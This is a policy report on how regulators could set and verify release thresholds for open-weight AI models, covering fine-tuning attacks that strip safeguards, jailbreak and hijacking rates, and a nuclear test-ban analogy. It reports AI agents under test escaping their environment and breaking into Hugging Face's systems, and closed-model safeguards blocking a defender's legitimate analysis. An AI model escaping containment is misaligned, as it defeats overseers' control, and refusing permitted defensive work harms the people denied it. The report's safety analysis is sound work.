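*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for attacking protected models in a standard way, counts dozens of defences proposed over the past several years, but as of 2026 researchers agree little on which ones work. The toolkit measures whether a modified model obeys harmful requests and whether it remains generally capable. Without the second measure, a defence could look successful only because the attack broke the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists the real-world effectiveness of these defences as a key gap in the evidence.

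Tse and colleagues describe some more ambitious ideas. Developers might train a dangerous ability into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the release, but researchers have shown this only on a small scale. Developers might also encrypt the weights so that nobody can run or modify the model without authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. A model that needs the developer's permission to run would also lose much of what makes open weights useful.

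Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive enough fine-tuning on enough data, and think a practical method can only make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Such a method would still be useful under a rule that fixes the attacker's budget, since most of the actors the rule is meant to stop could not afford an attack if a safeguard raised its cost from $100 to $10 million. The developer should get credit only for the reduction in harmful capability that independent teams measure when they attack the protected model with the full budget, web access, and freedom to change their methods once they know how the safeguard works.

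## Absolute danger or added danger: choosing the release threshold

A regulator can apply a safety margin only after setting the release threshold. Under an absolute threshold, nobody may publish weights whose fine-tuned capability ceiling reaches a fixed level. Under a marginal threshold, the regulator works out what people can do with existing models and tools, and forbids the release only if the new model's ceiling is clearly higher.

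Let C be the new model's ceiling with the safety margin included, R the absolute threshold, A the capability already available, and d the extra capability the regulator will tolerate. The absolute rule forbids release when C ≥ R, and the marginal rule forbids it when C − A > d. Suppose R is 60 and d is 4. The absolute rule forbids releasing a model with a ceiling of 65, but the marginal rule allows it if attackers can already reach 64. If attackers can reach only 30, the absolute rule allows the release of a model with a ceiling of 50, but the marginal rule forbids it.

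### The case for measuring added danger

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton brought the marginal test into the policy debate. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, traces it to a December 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted anyone who claimed that open models increase a danger to show what an attacker could do without them and how well existing defences would work.

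The argument is that a ban has drawbacks, and it achieves nothing if the danger is the same with or without the release. Tse and colleagues accept this much, writing that an open model adds minimal risk if it only provides what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

A comparison with an already public model can also be easier to interpret than a score. Nobody knows how much harm a model with a ceiling of 50 on a set of harmless stand-in tests would cause. But if a similar model has been public for a year and investigators have traced little harm to it, releasing a new one with a ceiling of 51 is probably tolerable. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because harm from modified models is hard to trace and attackers may take more than a year to learn to use one.

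### What counts as already available

The result of a marginal test depends on how much danger exists without the release, and nobody has settled how to measure that. In 2024 NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, called for more research on the difference between tricking a closed model into helping with chemical or biological weapons and modifying an open one to do so. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

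Closed models are the hardest part of the baseline, because their developers restrict what users can get from them. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, cites a 2025 test by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. When testers used common tricks for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American reference models. Other closed models are not on general sale. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, its Fable 5 model without the cyber safeguards, only to vetted organisations. If a regulator counted Mythos 5 as "available", a developer could release weights that give everybody an ability that only selected organisations have.

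A fair baseline would therefore count closed models only for the help an attacker could get from them, and open models at the highest capability that fine-tuning could give them. Testing rival open models only as released, as OpenAI did when it evaluated gpt-oss, makes the baseline too low, and counting closed models at full strength makes it too high.

A measure of added danger should also account for running costs. Suppose a new model has the same ceiling as Kimi K3 but fits on two graphics cards, where K3 needs a large server. Comparing ceilings alone would show no added danger, even though many more people could run the new model. The regulator should compare the new model with what an attacker could already achieve on the same hardware, and repeat the comparison for cheaper hardware.

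### How small steps add up

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models already on the market, but it has also raised the main objection to relying on such comparisons. A series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, can reach a dangerous level even though every release passes the comparison. Tse and colleagues make the same point and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

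In the invented example below, six developers each publish a model, two months apart. The most capable open model at the start has a ceiling of 40. The marginal rule allows an increase of up to 4 points, and the absolute rule forbids any model with a ceiling of 60 or above.

| Developer | Month | Best ceiling already public | New model's ceiling | Marginal rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
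| A | 2 | 40 | 44 | Allows | Allows |
| B | 4 | 44 | 48 | Allows | Allows |
| C | 6 | 48 | 52 | Allows | Allows |
| D | 8 | 52 | 56 | Allows | Allows |
| E | 10 | 56 | 60 | Allows | Forbids |
| F | 12 | 60 | 64 | Allows | Forbids |

The last two columns assume that every release in the table happened, as it would under the marginal rule. The ceiling after n releases is A₀ + nd, so the models reach R after (R − A₀)/d releases, which here is 20/4, or five. With a tolerance of 2 points, they would still reach R, but after ten releases. That tolerance would also be hard to enforce, because some of the gpt-oss tests had margins of error of several points.

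Developer F can truthfully claim that its release adds only 4 points to what E has already published. Each of the others could have made the same claim, yet the ceiling rose by 24 points in a year. The marginal test suits a developer that cannot influence what the others do. A regulator can influence all six, so it should not take the earlier releases as given when its own rule allowed them.

Freezing the baseline would stop the creep. If the regulator compared every new model with the 40 that was public at the start and tolerated 8 points, nothing above 48 would pass. But this amounts to an absolute threshold of 48, and the creep would resume whenever the regulator updated the baseline.

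A better combination is to allow a model if its ceiling is below R, or if its ceiling is no higher than that of weights anyone can already download and run at the same cost. The exception keeps the persuasive part of the marginal argument, which is that forbidding a duplicate achieves little. Because it allows no increase over the existing public ceiling, permitted releases could never push the highest public ceiling past R, or raise it further once somebody outside the rule had pushed it past R. Measurement error would weaken this guarantee, because a model that appears equal may have a slightly higher ceiling.

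### How far open models trail closed ones

Some developers would rather compare an open release with the strongest closed models, since those are usually ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged by about four months. Its 2024 estimate, cited by Özcan and colleagues, was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In July 2026 the British institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and similar in cyber security to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That makes the lag about six months overall and four in cyber security.

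Suppose a regulator let developers publish any model no stronger than the best closed one. On the same invented scale, say the best closed model scores 55 and the frontier rises by 2 points a month, with open models five months behind at 45. Open models would reach 60 after seven and a half months, but the closed frontier would then be at 70, so they would still be 10 points under the threshold. The threshold would rise as fast as closed developers improved their models, and the regulator would never block an open model that stayed five months behind.

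The regulator could instead allow only what closed models could do a year earlier. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, this would delay a new open flagship by another five to eight months. Defenders would gain time to prepare, but the permitted level of capability would still rise without limit. Under an absolute threshold, governments could treat a closed model's reaching R as a warning to expect open developers to have a comparable model within months. That may be long enough to repair software, but it is far too short to prepare for a new biological threat.

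A single figure for the lag also hides large differences between tasks. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July, K3 failed in all 41 exploit-building tasks to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome. The strongest closed models, with safeguards off, did so in 20 on average, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3, announced a few weeks later, had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.6% on CyberGym) but was still far behind at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 76.5% on ExploitBench).

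GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly further training can improve one set of weights. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from later training. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, so the score rose by 30 points in about two months. The regulator in the last section's example expected one point a month. Z.AI has a developer's staff and hardware, and a professional team working from the published weights might have gained much less. Still, CAISI's comparison described what GLM-5.2 could do as released, and further training could probably have made it a good deal more capable.

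### What a worst-case rule would cost

A release rule based on the worst that anyone could make of each model would also take models away from people who use them well. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use so they can find and fix weaknesses first.

In the best recent example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack, so its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI also claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

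Supporters of a strict rule can reply that closed developers could give defenders better tools than any open model, and that Anthropic already does this with Mythos 5. Vetted access would have solved Hugging Face's problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software is less likely to get through the vetting, and a defender in a country on bad terms with the developer's government may have no chance. How much these people would lose under a strict rule depends on how many of them a vetting scheme could reach, and there is little experience of running one at that scale.

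Researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model and to check a developer's claims without its permission. Che and colleagues could not have tested fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 if Meta had kept it private. But that model had only 8 billion weights, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were smaller still. A strict threshold would still allow the release of models like these. It would hinder research that needs a very capable model, such as testing whether safeguards that hold in small models also hold in large ones. Developers could give vetted researchers access to the weights, but they would then be choosing who checks their claims.

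Countries without a leading AI company would become more dependent on those that have one. Simon Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant models last year, Chinese developers 35, and French and British developers one each. With open weights, a government or university can adapt a model to its own language and keep running it whatever happens abroad. Much of this work needs only a moderately capable model, but if the threshold stays fixed while closed models improve, the best permitted open model falls further behind each year.

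Businesses would lose a cheap alternative. The same newsletter reports that GLM-5.3 scores 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability at $0.68 a task, while Claude Opus 5 scores 63 at $2.34. Many companies can host the same open model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. By April 2026, Chinese developers, most of whose leading models are open, accounted for more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Firms can also run open models on their own premises when confidential data has to stay there.

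The total value of open AI models is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what they contribute to the economy and relied on related evidence, such as a projection that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Ordinary software is a poor guide to the value of the few most capable models, which are the only ones a high threshold would affect.

### Why nearly every strong model might fail

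Many dangerous abilities grow out of useful ones. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, but its model card reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as training increased. According to the newsletter, Z.AI meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, and its ability to exploit them rose even more. A good programming assistant has to understand how code fails, so a developer that wants a model to find flaws may not be able to avoid much of the ability to exploit them.

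Each cautious step in the estimate also lowers the chance of passing, and the model must pass in every dangerous field. A model with an 80% chance of passing in each of five fields would have only about a 33% chance of passing in all five if the results were independent. In practice the results would be correlated, so the chance would be higher, but still below 80%.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precaution of this kind burdens open developers most. It recommends more defences outside the model, such as security firms that repair vulnerabilities and suppliers that control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. Better defences would justify a higher threshold only where they are in place.

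Supporters of an absolute threshold answer more bluntly that if an attacker could turn nearly every strong general model into a serious weapon, then nearly every such model should fail. That result would not be evidence against the test. This seems right, but only if the threshold marks a level of real danger. A regulator who sets R low because the stand-in tests are uncertain would impose the burdens described above to prevent harm that may not occur. Governments should also say openly that an absolute threshold would, in practice, limit how capable any open model may be. They would then need to base the threshold on specific harms, such as a novice completing a step that now requires an expert, rather than on a model's rank among its rivals.

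### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues combines absolute red lines with a marginal comparison. Its three zones determine what a developer may do with the weights.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
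| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting sites take further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted people or particular uses, or hosts the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line in a field such as cyber offence or biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Tse and colleagues use the marginal comparison to decide how much testing a release needs. An open model that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits. A model level with the frontier would get standard tests, and one well below it would get lighter measures. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce testers, but it could go wrong if closed models were already past a red line, because an open model well below the frontier might also be past it and still receive the lightest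 checks.

Tse and colleagues set a threshold by weighing the conditions in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what those people could make it do and how much harm society can withstand. They recommend a holistic judgement and give no formula, so two careful regulators could put the same model in different zones.

The case for a lower limit on the released capability of open models is sound, but a regulator who applies it could easily count the danger from fine-tuning twice. In the last section's example, the released model scored 38 and the strongest team raised it to 52, a gain of 14. If the limit for a fine-tuned model is 60, a regulator who sees only released scores could set the limit at 46 to allow for a similar gain. Applying that lower limit to the fine-tuned score of 52, which is under 60, would wrongly block the model. A regulator who has measured how capable fine-tuning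 can make the model needs to lower the limit of 60 only to account for the lost monitoring and the inability to recall the model.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, in which Z.AI published the weights only after tests by vetted partners and a period of wider access. Their source is Z.AI's announcement on X of 14 August 2026, about two weeks before the planned publication of the weights. The announcement could therefore describe Z.AI's plans, but not whether the company finished the evaluations or what the results were.

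Press reports of the announcement support part of the account. According to Axios, Z.AI warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Baptista and Chen report that selected launch partners would get access first, and that only verified users could use the most sensitive cyber functions. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.AI. He believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

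The order of events is less clear. SiliconANGLE reported at launch that GLM-5.3 was already available through Z.AI's coding subscription, which starts at $18 a month according to the newsletter. Ordinary customers could therefore use the hosted model, presumably with its safeguards on, while the weights were still private. The partners may have tested it before the launch or had access to functions that subscribers lacked, but subscribers could also use the model during the announcement's "partners first" period. Z.AI also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights, apparently before those of the main model.

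The main model's weights are now on Hugging Face, which counts about 410,000 downloads in a month. The model card lists scores for coding and hacking but no results from a safety evaluation. Z.AI may have unpublished results, but by the framework's own standard it should not have moved from the yellow zone to full publication without good reason to think that even a maliciously fine-tuned GLM-5.3 would pose an acceptable risk. Restrictions on the hosted version don't provide that reason, because Z.AI cannot control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public, as it acknowledged in its announcement.

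The delay was still worthwhile. It gave partners time to look for and fix flaws before everyone had the tool, and Z.AI chose to wait despite commercial pressure to publish. But two weeks is a modest form of staged release, and Z.AI set that length before it knew what the tests would show.

Other developers may not wait. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises an earlier developer's release decision for resting on a "moving target", with internal standards and no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues describe the general problem that one company can freely publish a model another would consider too dangerous to release.

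### Rewarding releases that pass

The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal addresses the opposite concern, that American companies publish too few open models. American AI companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation, which is training a smaller model to copy a stronger one. Under the proposal, a company would in return commit to publishing capable open versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

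The independent evaluation would remove the conflict of interest in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. The schedule could also help evaluators, who would know months ahead which model to expect and could hire several teams to fine-tune it. Moonshot's timetable for K3 did not allow for that.

The Manhattan Institute wants American models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It argues that some models would meet all three conditions, though the range may be narrow. Whether any model can do so depends on the release threshold. If the strongest Chinese open model has a ceiling A that is already at or above R, no American model could beat it on capability in that field and also pass an absolute test. Under a marginal test with some tolerance, a somewhat stronger American model could always pass, and each round of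 competition could raise the ceiling again, as in the table of six developers.

The model could instead be cheaper, more reliable or more useful overall than its competitors while remaining weaker in dangerous fields. Keeping it weaker would be easier in biology than in hacking, where filtering the training data is less effective.

American open models might also make ordinary use safer. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's finding that attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. It also cites CAISI's finding that gpt-oss, an American open model, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A hospital that switched to a more resistant model would be better protected, but a determined attacker could still use the Chinese weights or strip the safeguards from the American ones.

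Hedlin proposes that the American government pay for open models directly. It would publish performance and safety criteria and promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models met them. The safety criteria would matter more than the money, since every developer would build the strongest model that could still pass. Under the Manhattan Institute's exchange, a company that prefers to keep its weights private might be glad if its models failed, so Congress would have to decide how long a company could keep its antitrust protection without publishing anything.

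## How states could agree on an estimate

A government that regulates alone can appoint its own testers and settle any doubt itself. Under an international agreement, testers who do not trust one another have to reach the same estimate. If the release threshold is 60 and one country's laboratory scores a model at 58 while another's scores it at 64, the two governments will disagree about whether the developer may publish.

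### Why open weights look easy to check

In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and Stephen Casper, first author of the survey of open technical problems cited earlier, argued in The Wire China that open weights are an unusually good subject for cooperation between the US and China. With a closed model, one government has to trust the other's account of a system it cannot examine. Anyone can download an open model, so researchers in either country can test it against a shared standard without special access or equipment.

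Loke and Casper also think the two governments want similar things. Both treat open models as a source of growth, and a serious incident would turn the public against such models in both countries. Neither can deal with the problem alone, because the files cross borders easily. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models downloaded from the site come from Chinese companies. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a joint working group of technical and policy experts, which might later write standards for high-risk open models. They warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other in their wider rivalry.

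Open weights are easy to check, but only after a release that nobody can undo. Somebody has to estimate the most that fine-tuning could make the model do before then, while the company still keeps the weights secret. Tse and colleagues say that an audit of an open-weight system needs full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, because attackers will change the model directly.

A developer loses little by giving its weights to a foreign tester a few weeks early if the model passes, since everybody will soon have them. If the model fails, the developer must keep the weights private, but a rival government will already have a copy of a model that both sides consider too dangerous to release.

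### Tests that already cross borders

CAISI, part of the American government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), regularly tests Chinese open models and has reported on several. NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, as the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) placed that model about eight months behind the frontier.

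CAISI is an expert tester, but it is not neutral. According to NIST, the US AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, assess "adversary AI systems" and report on the state of international competition.

Competent estimates can differ widely, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek presented the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, but CAISI judged it closer to the older GPT-5. The British institute's estimate for the same model, four to seven months, is lower than CAISI's. It covers only cyber security, while CAISI combined five fields, including mathematics and abstract reasoning.

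The sources also disagree about the trend. CAISI sees the gap between American and Chinese models widening, the British institute sees open models catching up, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, shows a roughly constant gap.

Chinese institutions test open models too. Loke and Casper report that China's internet regulator last year urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a leading think tank with government links tested 15 open coding models in China for misuse and other risks. They don't mention a Chinese counterpart to CAISI's reports on named foreign models.

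The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came closest to what a release agreement would need. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. K3 averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The institutes also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

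Two governments can therefore agree on tests and publish one set of results within days. But Britain and the United States are close allies, and the published accounts describe no attempt to fine-tune K3. A Chinese institute would also find the comparison hard to repeat, because the testers turned off the system-level safeguards on the American models, which outsiders cannot do. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) also describes those models as unnamed.

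### Four ways to settle the number

States could write a fixed procedure for the fine-tuning test, let each side run its own test, appoint a neutral body to run it, or use a proxy measure that needs no fine-tuning. The table compares these options.

| Method | Who could game it | What it exposes | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe, with the same training data, budget and tasks for every model | The developer, by preparing the model for the recipe | Training methods and test questions, to everyone who runs it | Quickly, as attackers find better methods |
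| Each side tests and the higher estimate counts | The rival state, by exaggerating | Unpublished weights, to the rival state | Slowly, since each side can use its latest methods |
| Neutral body tests | Whoever chooses its staff or supplies the model | Weights, questions and tuned models, all in one place | Slowly, if it keeps skilled staff |
| Stand-in, such as training compute or months behind the frontier | The developer for compute, frontier companies for months | Little about the model, though compute records may be sensitive | Compute limits become too loose, and a limit in months rises with the frontier |

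The states would agree on a fixed recipe that specifies the training examples, the number of steps, the size and placement of the adapter, the scaffold and the dangerous tasks. Two honest laboratories that followed the recipe should get similar scores. The score would still be a lower bound, but both sides would know how the testers obtained it.

A developer who knows the test recipe can prepare for it. A safeguard such as TAR, which failed against only one of Che and colleagues' attacks, could pass the test if the recipe left that attack out. The states could write a large set of recipes and draw a few at random on the day of the test. This would make cheating harder, although developers could still prepare for the whole set.

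A fine-tuning recipe can also suit some model designs better than others. Li and colleagues found that adapters on the attention layers improve mixture-of-experts models less than adapters on the experts do. A treaty that specified adapters on the attention layers would underestimate these models, which would favor any country whose developers relied on them. Correcting the recipe later would mean reopening the negotiations, and each government would first work out which of its own models would fail under the new version.

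The fine-tuning recipe is sensitive because it is a tested set of instructions for making a model more dangerous. OpenAI kept the details of its recipe for gpt-oss private. If the biology test questions leaked, developers could train on the answers, and attackers might learn which steps experts consider hardest.

**The higher of two estimates.** Taking the higher estimate seems reasonable because the ceiling is a maximum, but it gives each government a veto over the other's releases if testers can refuse to prove their scores. Suppose the threshold is 60 and a Chinese developer wants to publish a model. Chinese testers measure 48 and American testers report 66, so the release is blocked. The American team may be better at fine-tuning, or it may have invented the result. To prove the score, it would have to hand over its modified model or its method, either of which would help the Chinese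 testers gain 18 points of dangerous capability. China would lose more from such vetoes, since its companies publish most of the leading open models.

Other ways of combining the two numbers don't solve the problem. If the states used the lower estimate, each government could approve its own companies' models. If they used the average, the American team could block the release by reporting 72. They could add a third laboratory and use the middle score, so that one dishonest team could not decide the outcome. With a third score of 52, the model would pass. But if the team that reported 66 was honest, the states would have ignored the best evidence about the ceiling.

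A better rule would count the higher estimate only if a third party could reproduce it. The state that made the estimate would show its method to the third party in confidence, and the rival state would learn only whether the third party had reproduced the score.

A neutral body could make the estimate. This would make exaggeration harder, but the states would have to agree on who runs the body and where it keeps its computers. No existing national institute would qualify, and Concordia AI, an independent Chinese organisation, was commissioned to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. The body would need enough hardware to fine-tune models like K3 and enough time to do it properly, which Moonshot's timetable for K3 would not have allowed. Spies would also have good reason to target it, since one theft could get them unpublished weights, hazardous test questions and models that the staff had deliberately made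 dangerous.

A developer might submit a weaker version of the model than it planned to publish. The body could guard against this by recording a cryptographic hash of the submitted weights file, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. After publication, anyone could download the weights, compute their hash and check that it matches the recorded one.

Training compute could stand in for the estimate, since states could measure it without dangerous questions or access to the weights. But a limit on the compute used to train the base model would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike because they share a base, even though Z.AI's later training made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking. Counting all later training would help, but the developer keeps those records and could leave some runs out. Chinese developers may also be unwilling to show American inspectors which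 chips they use while American export controls remain in force.

If an agreement required open models to stay at least six months behind the frontier, whether DeepSeek V4 Pro complied would depend on the estimate used. It would pass on CAISI's figure of eight months and fail on DeepSeek's own account, while the British estimate would leave the answer open. Such a limit would also let the companies at the frontier influence what others could publish. If they delayed a stronger model, open models would look closer to the frontier and might have to wait.

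Stand-ins such as training compute and released capability are more useful for deciding which models need the full fine-tuning test. A state could require the test for every model above a modest level of either, and exempt small models.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit that depended on an uncertain estimate, and they argued until 1990 over how to make that estimate. Loke and Casper do not mention this history. The comparison with AI models is this report's own illustration.

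The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground nuclear weapon tests to an explosive yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A former negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegation left the number to the two leaders. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, and van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mainly because it would disturb the American weapons programme least.

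Each side planned to measure the other's tests from a distance, using the waves that an explosion sends through the ground. Seismologists converted the size of these waves into a yield with a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + b,

where M is the measured magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. Scientists had fitted the constants A and B to explosions of known yield, and b corrects for the rock beneath the test site.

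Most of the trouble came from b. The American formula was based on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well, so the same bomb looked larger when exploded there. American scientists had known of the problem since 1965, when they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got an estimate of 300 kilotons.

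The estimates also had random error. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that this gave the Soviets room to cheat, but a country that cheated could not choose the direction of the error. A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would have about one chance in five, and three such tests would all be measured at 150 or less under 1% of the time.

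The correction for the rock did more lasting damage. After the limit took effect in 1976, the American air force reported several Soviet tests well above it, and Moscow rejected the complaints. A scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The correction applies to a logarithm, so halving it reduces the error factor only to its square root. If, hypothetically, the Nevada formula had doubled the apparent yield, a 150-kiloton test would have been estimated at 300 kilotons without correction and about 212 with half of it.

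From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for the geology. Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in yield estimates to delay one. They wrote as critics of those officials, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had access to secret intelligence, supported the technical part of their case. In *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), the committee ruled out any major Soviet violation and found the record consistent with full compliance or a few slight breaches. It also thought the uncertainty had been reason enough to negotiate better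 checks.

The original treaty contained a partial remedy. Once both countries had ratified it, they would exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, and each could then correct its formula. The United States did not ratify, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988.

Talks on stronger checks had begun in November 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In August and September 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The American government claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3, so a 150-kiloton test would be measured at between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

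Even the preferred method, CORRTEX, was imprecise enough to make a lawful test look like a violation. At the Nevada explosion, it gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test had complied, and the chief American negotiator said that neither side had a problem with it.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force on 11 December. Each side could now measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons on site, and inspect the site of any test above 35. The senators noted that to hide a large explosion, a country would now have to make it look like one of about 35 kilotons, which is much harder than making it look like 150.

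### What carries over to AI models

The states could keep the safety margin separate from the estimate. The 1977 panel built its caution into the estimate, so a reading above 150 kilotons could reflect a large explosion or a deliberately small correction, and American officials treated such readings as evidence of cheating. Testers of AI models should instead report their highest measured score and their best estimate of what they missed. The states could then negotiate a safety margin, and everyone could see how much of a failing result came from it.

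States could set the trigger for a full fine-tuning test well below the release threshold, following the example of the 35 and 50 kiloton levels. If only models close to the threshold needed testing, a developer could avoid the test by hiding a small part of its training. With a much lower trigger, it would have to hide most of the model's ability.

A companion treaty applied the same limit, 150 kilotons for a single explosion, to nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* (1976) explains that peaceful nuclear explosives use essentially the same technology as weapons. A release agreement would likewise have to cover models that universities and security firms publish for good purposes.

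Verification also put secrets at risk. The senators warned that Soviet intelligence might use inspections to learn about American weapons, and the 1990 protocol gave the host country the right to escort inspectors, examine their equipment and search their baggage. An AI developer could require testers to work on its computers, so that the weights never left the building. But the testers would then have to give the developer their questions and training data, which the developer might copy.

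### Where the comparison fails

The country that sets off a nuclear explosion can measure its true yield from the radioactive debris. Testers cannot measure how capable fine-tuning could make a model, and can only establish a lower bound. Better instruments brought estimates of Soviet yields closer to a fixed number, but the limit of what fine-tuning can achieve with a published model keeps rising.

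Seismic waves also reached foreign stations without anyone's permission, so each government always had some evidence of its own. An unpublished model produces no such evidence. If the developer already sells access to the model, as Moonshot did with K3, foreign testers can send it prompts but cannot modify its weights.

Errors also have different consequences for models. Overestimating a Soviet yield led to an unfair accusation but did not prevent the next test. Overestimating how dangerous fine-tuning could make a model would block a harmless release, and underestimating it would allow the release of a dangerous one. The treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The same tolerance would be riskier for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

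Finally, the treaty limited tests by only two governments, whereas private companies in many countries publish AI models. Any of these companies could release a model that the signatories had never seen.

### Calibrating on models that are already public

The Soviet and American scientists improved their estimates by measuring the same explosions. Laboratories in several countries could do something similar by fine-tuning the same published AI model with the same budget and comparing scores. Nobody would have to reveal unpublished weights, and no release would depend on the result, so a government would have less reason to exaggerate. The laboratories could begin with the harmless stand-in tests that developers already use and leave more sensitive questions until they trusted one another more.

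The figures below are invented.

| Public model | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Second | 58 | 51 | 7 |
| Third | 61 | 56 | 5 |

Laboratory A scores about six points higher each time, perhaps because its training is more effective. Suppose Laboratory B then tests an unpublished model alone and measures 55, below the threshold of 60. Laboratory A would probably have measured about 61, so the states should block the release. If the differences had been 6, −4 and 11, no single correction would work, and the states would need a wider margin or more testers.

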